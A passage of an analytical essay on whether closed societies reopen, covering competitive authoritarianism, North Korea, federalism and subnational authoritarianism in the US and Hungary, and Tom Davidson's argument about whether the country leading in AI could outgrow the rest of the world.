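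In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found a similar pattern among less closed regimes. They distinguished Western leverage, a government's vulnerability to outside pressure, from linkage, the density of its country's ties to the West, such as trade, migration and study abroad. They followed 35 regimes that in the early 1990s held elections the opposition could win, though the rulers still abused their power. By 2008, 15 had democratised, 19 were still of the same mixed type, and only Russia had become fully authoritarian.

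Regimes with extensive linkage, meaning close ties to the West, generally democratised. Where linkage was low, the outcome depended on how well organised the ruling party and the state were. Leverage, meaning a government's vulnerability to Western pressure, did less by itself. Levitsky and Way had already argued in *International Linkage and Democratization* that pressure such as conditions on aid was rarely enough. Slovakia had strong linkage, and in 1997 European Union leaders left it out of the first group of applicants to start membership talks because of how its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, was governing. Slovaks wanted to join, and in the 1998 election the opposition won enough seats to replace him.

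This theory is hard to test against national income as a rival explanation. Van de Walle (2012), in *Between Authoritarianism and Democracy*, notes that linkage rises with income, which may encourage democracy by itself. He also questions how Levitsky and Way chose their cases, since they group Botswana with the far more repressive Belarus and leave out similar regimes such as Nigeria's. They rate 35 countries as low, medium or high on linkage, leverage and organisation, which allows 27 combinations, so there is little more than one country for each on average.

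The years they studied were also unusually favourable. Levitsky and Way (2020) write that after the Cold War outright dictatorship became too difficult for all but a few states, which usually had nuclear weapons, oil or a huge domestic market. They include South Africa among the countries where domestic conditions already favoured democracy, which is another reason not to credit sanctions alone. Linkage may also offer less protection than it once seemed. Nicaragua has close ties to the United States through trade and emigration, yet in 2021 President Daniel Ortega's government arrested seven possible challengers before an election.

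### North Korea and the friends of closed states

Caplan expects the freer neighbours of a hermit state to overwhelm it in the long run. North Korea has survived since 1948 beside South Korea, which shares its language and now has about thirty times its income per head. The regime also survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Outsiders have predicted its collapse for decades, but the founder's grandson now rules the country.

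Keeping power in the family may have solved the problem of succession in North Korea. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, an exchange on Caplan's Econlib blog, one contributor suggests that dictators eliminate anyone as ruthless as they are, leaving milder successors, whereas the head of a dynasty can choose an equally brutal son. Another doubts that ruthlessness and skill run in families so reliably. Contact with a freer society didn't have the effect on Kim Jong Un that Caplan would predict. Kim went to school in Switzerland as a teenager, but in 2020 his government passed a law that allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and television.

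China, a powerful closed neighbour, has also protected North Korea's regime. In late 1950 American-led forces had overrun most of North Korea when Chinese troops drove them back, and China still accounts for nearly all of the country's recorded trade. North Korea has since built nuclear weapons, so nobody can remove its rulers without considerable risk, however poor it becomes. Albania was similarly isolated, but it broke with China in 1978 and had no nuclear weapons. Its communist government lost power within three years of the revolutions of 1989.

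North Korea has been closed for 78 years, so rich, open neighbours can't be relied on to reopen a particular country within a lifetime. But one case doesn't show that closed societies usually stay closed. If they reopened at a constant rate, after fifty years on average, about one in five would still be closed after 78 years.

Closed states now help each other. The chapter *Levitsky and Way and Competitive Authoritarianism* discusses the two scholars' term "Black Knight", meaning a patron that can blunt Western pressure. Russia has played this part for North Korea. In 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the country, and in April 2025 both governments confirmed that North Korean soldiers had fought for Russia against Ukraine. That September, Kim Jong Un stood beside Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at a military parade in Beijing.

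China has given the generals who seized power in Myanmar in 2021 more direct help. Rebels captured the city of Lashio in 2024 but handed it back to the army in April 2025 under Chinese pressure. The army held elections between December 2025 and January 2026. It had already dissolved the party that won the previous election, and the army's allies won easily.

The United States has reduced its support for critics of closed governments. In 2025 it shut down its foreign aid agency, USAID, which had paid for many independent newspapers and civic groups abroad. Radio Free Asia, which broadcasts to closed countries including China and North Korea, suspended its news service that October for lack of funds.

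In the reopening model, these changes lower b, the influence of open polities, and raise d, the influence of closed ones. Gunitsky's work on hegemonic shocks also suggests that the balance shifts as great powers rise and fall. It can shift quickly, because a closed government that depends on a patron is vulnerable when the patron is busy elsewhere. Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria fell in December 2024, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Assad's allies Iran and Hezbollah. But the rebels who overthrew him were Syrian, and their Islamist leaders had no record of holding competitive elections.

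The survival claim is much easier to defend than the restoration claim, because it only requires open societies to hold out. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with one of the world's largest armies and failed to take Kyiv or replace the elected government. Western countries sent weapons and money, but they didn't have to occupy territory, persuade a dictator's heirs or build new institutions, because Ukrainians already had a government they were willing to fight for.

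## Do federations protect their members from closing?

Outsiders who want to reopen a closed country usually have no legal authority there, so they have to rely on armies, money or persuasion. The members of a federation run many of their own affairs, but they share a central government with its own courts, and people can move freely between them. If one member closes, the centre can in principle enforce the rights of that member's citizens. But the centre can also shield that member's rulers, subsidise them, or close the members itself.

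### Two governments over the same people

James Madison made the classic case for federation as a safeguard in *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. In a single republic, people hand all their power to one government and guard against abuse by dividing that government into departments. In a "compound republic", they first split power between a state and a national government, then divide each into departments. Madison called the result a "double security" because the two governments would control each other while each also controlled itself.

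Madison worried about oppression by majorities as well as by rulers, and he thought majorities were more dangerous in small republics. He argued that a large country has so many interests and sects that a majority will seldom unite to oppress anyone. He predicted that if Rhode Island left the union, its majorities would oppress people so often that its citizens would soon want a ruler who didn't answer to voters at all. Hume had trusted small states because their subjects can see what the prince is doing, but this does little to protect a minority whose neighbours approve of his actions.

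In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that barred new companies from selling ice without a licence. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented and gave another argument for leaving states alone. He argued that a state should be free to act as a laboratory, trying new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Wisconsin, for example, had passed the first American unemployment insurance law that January, and Congress created a national system three years later. But some experiments do put the rest of the country at risk, because a state that changes who may vote can also change who sits in Congress.

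The political scientist Barry Weingast was more interested in protecting wealth. A government strong enough to enforce property rights can also confiscate property, and Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that federalism had helped to solve this problem. What he called market-preserving federalism has five conditions:

1. At least two levels of government rule the same land and people, each with its own defined powers.
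2. Institutions protect each level's autonomy, so that neither depends on the other's goodwill.
3. The members have the main responsibility for regulating their own economies.
4. The members form a common market and can't put up trade barriers against each other.
5. The members can't print money or borrow without limit, so they bear the cost of their own mistakes.

Under Weingast's conditions, a member that plunders its businesses will lose them to its neighbours, and nobody will make up the lost revenue. This is Tiebout's competition between towns with a ban on bailouts. Weingast's examples are England in the 18th century, the United States in the 19th and early 20th, and China in the 15 years before he wrote. The Chinese case shows that his conditions have little to do with openness, since no Chinese province could vote out its leaders. The economic claim is also disputed. In a reply quoted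 in Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism*, Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman (1997) argued that under many plausible conditions federal systems won't behave as Weingast predicts, and that further decentralisation may make them less efficient.

### One-party rule in the American South

Weingast took his first two conditions from the political scientist William Riker, as the Mercatus Center's *A State and Local Federalist Relationship Must Be Market-Preserving* explains. But in *Federalism* (1964), Riker argued that the main beneficiaries of American federalism were white Southerners, whom it left free to oppress Black people, and that Americans who disapproved of racism should therefore disapprove of federalism.

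*Subnational Authoritarianism in the United States* (Gibson, 2013) recounts that after the Civil War, Congress granted citizenship to four million people and the vote to more than a million. Federal troops stopped protecting these rights in 1877. Starting in 1890, Southern states adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices to keep Black citizens from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. Many poor whites also lost the vote, and the Democratic Party won almost every election in the region for over half a century. Americans as a whole could still vote out a president, but Black Southerners had no ordinary means of removing the sheriffs, judges and governors who ruled them.

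In his article *Boundary Control*, Edward Gibson argues that such a regime survives inside a democracy because its rulers keep conflict local. Their opponents are too weak to win at home and need allies in the rest of the country, so the rulers try to cut them off from those allies. To do this, the rulers concentrate power in institutions they control, gain influence in national politics, and monopolise the links between their region and the centre. The article begins with an example from Mexico, where the governor of Oaxaca chose his own successor soon after the country had become democratic at the national level.

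Southern Democrats wrote the election rules and ran the police. Their members of Congress faced no serious opponents, so they were re-elected for decades and rose by seniority to chair important committees. The House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and Southern senators blocked every one. Black Southerners who couldn't vote still counted when Congress divided House seats among the states, so disenfranchising them gave each white voter there more weight in Washington. For about seventy years, the states that most needed restraint had enough power in Congress to prevent the national government from playing the restraining role Madison had expected of it.

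### Leaving for a state where one could vote

Black Southerners could still leave. About 1.5 million moved north between 1915 and 1930, and more than 4 million moved north and west between 1940 and 1970. Southern employers and officials wanted their labour and tried to stop the first wave. The city of Macon, Georgia, demanded a $25,000 licence fee from recruiters, and police pulled people off northbound trains. But no state could legally bar its residents from leaving, because the Constitution lets Americans move between states, and the migrants needed no visa to settle in another state.

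In Chicago or Detroit they also gained a vote for Congress, which had authority over Mississippi. Hardly any other emigrants from a closed society have been able to vote for a legislature with authority over the place they left. Cubans in Miami, for example, can vote for Congress, but Congress can't write Cuba's election laws.

Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini (2023), in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences*, examined how the migrants changed politics in the places that received them. Migrants may have chosen places that were already becoming friendlier to civil rights, so simply comparing places with more and fewer arrivals could mislead. They instead predicted arrivals from where earlier migrants had settled. A northern county that already had many people from Alabama in 1940 would tend to receive more whenever many people left Alabama, whatever the county's politics. This method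 works only if such counties weren't going to become more supportive of civil rights anyway.

In the 2021 version of the study, each extra percentage point in a county's Black population raised the Democratic share of the vote for Congress by 1.8 points. Outside the South, the Democrats were by then the party pushing for racial equality. The Democratic gain is too large to have come from Black voters alone. Roughly seven white voters must have switched to the Democrats for every ten Black migrants who arrived. One reason may be that the migrants made conditions in the South harder to ignore, since local newspapers were more likely to report a Southern lynching in counties that had received more migrants.

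Members of Congress whose districts had received more migrants were also more likely to sign discharge petitions for civil rights bills. These petitions force a bill out of committee and onto the House floor, which mattered a great deal when Southerners chaired the committees. But members also became more polarised by party on race. Before 1964 the civil rights agenda mainly concerned the South, so supporting it required little of Northern whites, and many of them later resisted desegregation in their own cities.

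Departures may have weakened protest in the South, as Hirschman would have feared, since the region lost the equivalent of 40% of its 1940 Black population. The study doesn't measure this effect. Those who stayed still built a mass movement and succeeded partly by making a local conflict national. On 7 March 1965, Alabama state troopers beat people marching for the vote in Selma in front of television cameras. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August. It suspended literacy tests, let federal officials register voters, and required states with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years.

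Whether this answers Riker depends on the alternative to federalism. The South had tried to secede to keep slavery, and an independent South would have had no Voting Rights Act. A single national election law might have protected Black voters much sooner. But Southern Democrats would have helped write that law, and a bad one would have left migrants with no state where they could vote freely.

### American states since 2000

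Some political scientists think a milder version of the problem has returned. Grumbach (2022), in *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, scored each state's elections from 2000 to 2018 on 51 indicators, including waiting times at polling places, rules on voter registration, and how far district boundaries favour one party. The method resembles marking an exam whose questions vary in how much they reveal. In each year a state has a hidden democracy score θ, and the model expects its result on indicator j to be

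β<sub>j</sub>θ − α<sub>j</sub>

where β<sub>j</sub> measures how closely that indicator tracks the hidden score and α<sub>j</sub> how demanding it is. The data determine both, so Grumbach didn't have to decide in advance how much each indicator should count.

He then compared score changes in states that came under full Republican control with changes elsewhere over the same years. Republican control lowered a state's score by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations. Close competition between the parties, polarisation and changes in a state's racial make-up explained much less. North Carolina was among the most democratic states in 2000 and close to the bottom by 2018. Republicans won 50.3% of the state's two-party vote for the US House that year and 10 of its 13 seats.

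*The Myth of Measuring Democracy*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, attacked an earlier draft of the index with 61 indicators. It pointed out that large majorities support some policies that lowered a state's score, such as requiring voters to show identification. Sixteen of the indicators also measured gerrymandering, the drawing of districts for partisan advantage, which Republicans had recently done more of. Grumbach conceded that the clash between democracy scores and popular opinion was a fundamental problem he hadn't solved. The published version moves incarceration and civil liberties into a separate, broader index. He also reran the analysis with 100,000 sets of random weights, and the Republican effect held. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because most random weightings will still count gerrymandering heavily if many indicators measure it.

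Gerrymandering matters a lot for the capacity for correction because it makes a party harder to remove from power. Voter identification rules matter less unless they keep many eligible people from voting. A majority can also support a rule that makes it harder for a future majority to change course, so a rule's popularity doesn't show that it preserves the capacity for correction.

The overall trend is better than the title of Grumbach's article suggests. Rhodes (2025), in *Laboratories of democratic renewal*, built a similar score from 53 indicators and found that most states improved between 2000 and 2022, 14 of them substantially, though some declined. Changes in his measure and Grumbach's have a correlation of 0.76, so the two don't contradict each other. Grumbach himself says recent differences between states are far smaller than those of the Jim Crow era, when Southern states enforced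 segregation by law. North Carolina is not closed, since its voters elected Democratic governors in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

Federal courts have been an unreliable check on US states. In 2013 the Supreme Court in effect ended the Voting Rights Act's requirement that some states get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In 2016 an appeals court struck down much of a North Carolina voting law because it had targeted Black voters. But in 2019, in a case about North Carolina's districts, the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts can't hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering.

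Grumbach found that states as different as Alabama and Wisconsin made similar changes once the same national party controlled them. A national party can therefore make many states fail in the same way, so the fifty states provide much less redundancy than Landau hoped. They are also worse laboratories for policy than Brandeis imagined. Grossmann says in *Is democracy declining in the American states*, an interview with Grumbach, that parties copy electorally successful policies only from states their own side runs.

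### Hungary inside the European Union

The European Union (EU) is less than a federation. It has no army, can't send officials to register voters, and lets members leave. But it has binding laws, a common market and free movement, and it transfers large sums to its poorer members. Viktor Orbán became prime minister of Hungary in 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament. His party, Fidesz, replaced the constitution, rewrote the election law, and brought most of the courts and media under the influence of loyalists.

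In *The European Union's authoritarian equilibrium*, Kelemen (2020) argued that EU membership helped keep governments like Orbán's in power. He gave three reasons. Fidesz belonged to the largest party group in the European Parliament, which valued its votes and protected it. EU funds paid for investment and enriched firms close to the government. And Hungarians who disliked the regime could move to Vienna or Berlin, and many of them sent money home. EU governments can also protect one another. Suspending a member's voting rights requires all the other members to agree, and Poland's government, which was in trouble over its own courts, promised to protect Hungary. American states can't shield one another from federal law in this way.

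In Weingast's terms, Orbán didn't bear the full consequences of his mistakes. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, EU money makes a government less dependent on its citizens and so less likely to give in when they threaten to leave. Emigration also gave Hungarians much less influence over the centre than the Great Migration gave Black Americans. A Hungarian in Berlin can't vote in German national elections, although the German government helps decide how the EU treats Hungary. Hungary's rules also made it harder for emigrants to affect elections at home. Emigrants who still had an address in Hungary had to vote in person at a consulate, while ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who overwhelmingly supported Fidesz, could vote by post.

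Fidesz left its European party group in 2021, and the EU had by then adopted a rule that let it withhold money without unanimity. *Efforts to Disrupt the Authoritarian Equilibrium within the EU* (2021) asks whether these two changes had upset Kelemen's equilibrium. At that point there was little sign that they had. Hanelt (2024), in *Supranational Tug of War*, traced the EU's dealings with Hungary and Poland up to the end of 2021 and found that its responses were often slow and ineffective.

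In December 2022 the EU suspended about €6.3 billion in funding for Hungary over corruption and the rule of law, and it held back much more under other rules. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, judged that Hungary had done enough to receive about €10 billion of the frozen money. It announced this the day before a summit on starting membership talks with Ukraine, which Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had threatened to block. The European Parliament later sued the Commission over the decision. Whatever the Commission's reasons, a member that can veto a union's plans is in a strong position to bargain for its money.

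On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Orbán, who had governed for 16 years (Pala, 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*). Tisza won a two-thirds majority of its own, helped by election rules that Fidesz had written to favour the largest party. Magyar had campaigned on getting the frozen funds released (Antena 3, *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*). Around €18 billion was still frozen when he took office (Fakti, *Historic day for Hungary*). In late May he and the Commission agreed to release up to €16.4 billion of it in return for reforms, with 27 principal targets and more than a hundred others. Hungary applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had refused to do, and strengthened its anti-corruption agency.

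The EU released the first €4.2 billion in October, after Hungary's government had amended more than 100 laws (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026). When the Commission proposed that release in September, it was still assessing Hungary's request for €10 billion in recovery money. About €2 billion more remained blocked over asylum, academic freedom and a child protection law that restricts the rights of sexual minorities.

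The EU probably helped to bring about Orbán's defeat, but nobody can say by how much. *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a Hungarian economy that had stagnated for years. Magyar could credibly promise money that Orbán couldn't get. Polish voters had removed a similar government in 2023, also while the EU was withholding funds. But Orbán stayed in power for more than three years after the EU froze Hungary's funds, and he blamed Brussels for the freeze. Magyar was also an unusually effective opponent, a Fidesz insider who broke with the party in 2024 and accused it of corruption.

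Hungary had not fully closed, since voters could still change the government at an election. Its case therefore shows how a union might help members keep the capacity for correction, but it is weaker evidence on whether a union can restore that capacity. The danger also remains, because a two-thirds majority lets Magyar rewrite the constitution much as Orbán did, and the EU will have less influence over how he uses that power once it has paid out the money.

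### When the centre closes first

All these cases depend on the centre being more open than the member. In Germany in 1932, the reverse was true. Prussia had about three-fifths of the country's people and its largest police force. A coalition led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun had governed it for most of the previous twelve years. The coalition lost its majority in April 1932 but stayed on as a caretaker because the Nazis and Communists, who together held most of the seats, couldn't agree on a replacement.

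On 20 July the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree to dismiss Braun's government and take over Prussia himself. He claimed the government could no longer keep order, after street fighting near Hamburg had killed 18 people. With some six million Germans out of work, the Social Democrats decided against a general strike and went to court instead. In October the judges ruled that Papen could run Prussia temporarily, but that Braun's ministers still legally held office. Papen kept control of the police. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over the police and added about 50,000 auxiliaries, most of them Nazi stormtroopers.

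Democracies also give central governments the kind of power Papen used to override a member. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students in. A central government that can override a member for good reasons can also do it for bad ones, as Papen did, and it is hard to write a constitution that allows only the first.

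A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a polity on its own has a probability p of closing in a century. In a federation, the centre closes with probability c and takes every member with it. If the centre stays open, it reopens a closed member with probability e. A member's chance of ending the century closed is then

c + (1 − c)p(1 − e)

If p is 0.2 and e is 0.5, joining makes a member safer as long as c is below about 0.11. With c at 0.05, the member's risk falls from 20% to 14.5%. But the chance that ten members all end up closed is at least 5%, compared with about one in ten million if they were separate and closed independently. A federation can therefore lower each member's risk of closing while making it far more likely that they all close.

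The size of e depends on who has influence at the centre. It was close to zero while Southern Democrats controlled the committees of Congress, and rose as migrants and their allies gained votes in the North. Open borders help most when people who leave a place can still vote for the government that has authority over it. Otherwise, open borders may mainly help local rulers by letting their opponents leave, especially if the centre is also sending those rulers money.

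Membership also can't replace having other countries nearby. By the end of March 1933 the Nazis controlled every state government in Germany, and Hitler's opponents had to flee to Prague, Paris or Zurich.

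## Could the country that leads in AI outgrow all the others?

Hitler's opponents could flee abroad in 1933 because Germany did not yet control its neighbours. By the summer of 1940 German troops held Prague and Paris, but they never reached London or New York. A country with a large enough lead could leave its opponents nowhere to flee. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. By his 2014 definition, an actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor might choose not to use them, but if it used them to dominate the world, the result would be a singleton.

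The country that leads in AI might grow so much faster than the others that it ends up producing almost everything, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He sets military questions aside and calls his conclusions tentative.

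### Why a lead could widen

Rich economies have recently doubled in size about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. Davidson argues that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can, combined with robots that do the physical work. A rich country today can build more factories but can't quickly produce more workers. After AGI it could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He represents this with the equation

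Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is k times its output.

Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. At first they grow by 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, a ratio of 6. After 49 years the outputs are 100 and about 2, a ratio of about 51, and the larger economy is growing at a rate of 100% a year. After 50 years the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe the period before growth reaches a physical limit.

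The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, 50 years late. This delay never changes, but it costs more and more as growth speeds up. In Davidson's own example, a country whose economy is 50% larger and grows at 3% a year is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower. In general, if the follower is L years behind and output doubles every D years, the leader produces

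2<sup>L/D</sup>

times as much. The leader can therefore outgrow the others if growth becomes very fast and they stay a fixed time behind.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a single economy, because each can use what the others make. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could keep trading with each other and outgrow it. With the same k and starting outputs of 1 and 3, after 30 years the isolated country's output would be about 1.4 and the rest of the world's would be 30. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output.

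He thinks the United States might pass that mark because of its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, and a similar gain relative to other countries would give the United States about 70%. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and although it led the Industrial Revolution, it never came close to producing half of the world's output.

A bloc of countries could outgrow the rest sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. Such a narrow majority would give the bloc little advantage at first. At 3% growth, it would be about eight months ahead of the rest of the world, so it would reach 99% of world output only if output eventually doubled about every five weeks. The bloc would also lose its majority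 if any one of those members left, unless smaller allies such as South Korea made up the difference.

No country makes everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of those chips. Davidson considers a case in which ending trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy then doubled at least once a year, it would soon recover. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserve its lead.

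However, the losses might not be equal. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output, and cutting off trade reduces its output to a third of what it was, while the other countries lose only half of theirs. Both sides then produce the same amount, and the leader no longer has a majority. The strength of its threat to stop trading therefore depends on how well it can replace what it buys from others.

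### Copying and leaks

Davidson finds one objection most convincing, which is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, publication or theft. Copying is usually easier than inventing. In the 20th century Japan and then China grew much faster than the United States, partly by adopting technology that already existed. AI spreads in the same way. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and published a graph showing it did better with more time to think. Davidson believes this alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, within months. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, and engineers can buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

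A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, instructing German workers on how to build robots in German factories. The German government could then tax those robots, and German engineers could study them. German firms might keep most of the gains if several American companies competed for this business, but a single company with a monopoly could take most of them for itself.

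Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know how hard that would be or whether any country would try, and he is less sure of this than of anything else in his argument. He thinks the most likely attempt would come from the United States and its allies, which already restrict sales of AI chips to China and could extend those controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same to the United States and its allies.

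Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied in a comment that diffusion might nearly stop once AIs do the research, because people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at today's pace, and a product would be obsolete before human engineers elsewhere had worked out how to make it. Secrets would also be safer, because hardly any humans would know them and a company can control its AIs more closely than it can control thousands of employees. He thought even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

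Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought that technology spreads mainly through sales and publication. He also expected other countries to copy technology using capable AI, either their own or rented from American companies. So the two disagree mainly about whether L shrinks when D does. The table gives the leader's output as a multiple of the follower's for two economies that differ only in the follower's delay.

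| Follower's delay | Output doubles every 30 years | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.01 | 1.26 | 16 |
| 8 months | 1.02 | 1.59 | 256 |

At today's growth rates, a delay of a few months in copying the leader makes almost no difference to a country's output. If output doubled every month and followers were still four months behind, the leader would produce 16 times as much. But if copying sped up as much as growth did, a four-month delay would shrink to about eight hours, and the leader's output would stay only 1% higher.

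They also disagree about how fast factories and robots can multiply. AI software may improve in a rapid burst and then level off. If building up industry takes years longer, other countries will get comparable AI in time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software burst and the industrial buildup to overlap, so that a leader would own more than half of the useful industry within months. No economy has ever doubled in a month, so past growth is little help in choosing between these views.

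### Could the winners turn on each other?

A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world also sets a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody starts the process.

He doubts that the fear would stop everyone. Some people will take the risk, as coup plotters do. The members may share an ideology that excludes outsiders but gives them no reason to exclude each other, or they may use AI to make binding promises. In a single country, the government can prevent half of the economy from breaking away. The precedent should therefore worry an alliance much more than a country, which is one reason to doubt that a broad democratic bloc would hold together long enough to outgrow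 its rivals.

### How a coup or a company could change the odds

Many Americans would object to shutting other democracies out of trade to dominate them, especially since it would make Americans poorer too. Davidson points out that a small group could ignore such objections if it had seized power. If obedient AIs ran the government and much of the economy, the group could also block any sale that helped another country catch up.

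The countries most able to outgrow the world may therefore be those that have already become closed societies. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading country has a 10% chance of a coup, and that its chance of outgrowing the world is 50% after a coup and 10% without one. The chance of a coup followed by domination is then 5%, and the chance of domination without a coup is 9%. If the country does come to dominate, the chance that it is a closed society is more than a third, even though the chance of a coup was only 10%. So the leading country's openness today is less reassuring than it seems.

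A company might also outgrow the world, and it could choose its sales to suit itself more easily than a government could. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Davidson suggests it might get one by automating its research before its competitors, then buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging other companies. It would still own very few of the world's factories and machines, which he values at about $400 trillion in total. If it acquired $1 trillion worth of them and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its factories and machines would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's.

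Davidson guessed that machines would double only about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, this would take almost nine years. He therefore considered the scenario less likely than domination by a country, but still "strikingly plausible". He later raised his estimate, because a company could start from much better AI than the first AGI. A government would have strong national security reasons to stop any company that tried, provided it noticed in time and didn't already depend on that company's AI.

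### Growth forecasts and the spread of AI

In the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), White House economists considered whether AI could widen the gaps between countries' economies as the Industrial Revolution did, and collected forecasts of how much it will raise output. Over ten years, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects a gain of 0.9 to 1.6%, Goldman Sachs expects 7%, and Aldasoro and colleagues expect 20 to 45%. Even a gain of 45% would add less than four percentage points to annual growth, so American output would still take more than ten years to double. Davidson estimates that a country's output has to double every couple of years for it to outgrow the world.

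Only one forecast on the Council's list reaches that speed. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, machines can do every human task and output grows by 45% a year, doubling in under two years. The other forecasts assume that AI will replace only part of human labour, and the Council excluded AGI from its analysis. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth much. If some essential work still needs people, that work will hold back the rest of the economy, and no country will pull away as his equation predicts.

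The Council argues that the lowest forecasts already look wrong, because AI investment added 1.3% to American output at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu's forecast, since building a data centre adds to output during construction whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive.

Computing power is much more concentrated than output. The Council reports that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the underlying data covered only 10 to 20% of the total. Almost all Chinese models are trained on American hardware. Model quality differs less between countries. Seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months. Use is spread even more widely, with Americans accounting for just 19% of ChatGPT's traffic. This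 fits Davidson's expectation that companies will sell AI wherever they can, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of AI use in 2024.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the best measure of how quickly AI spreads. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day, it took the top open model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. It counted ties in the open model's favor, and the lag rose to six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

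The true delay is probably longer. Epoch's researchers note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later estimated the delay at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber skills. The newsletter Interconnects objects that both CAISI and Epoch test models in simplified set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

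All these estimates are in months, and American restrictions on chip sales haven't stopped China from catching up. The German broadcaster DW reports that China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months, largely through open models, amid accusations that its companies stole intellectual property. But a country that copies the leader's best model and has a tenth of its chips can run only a tenth as many AI workers. Catching up through open models also depends on companies continuing to publish them. Many of the best are Chinese, so the Chinese government could cut off much of the supply.

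### How rivals might respond

Wealth alone doesn't give a country power over a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson accepted that he should have addressed this, but said a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disarm its rivals eventually.

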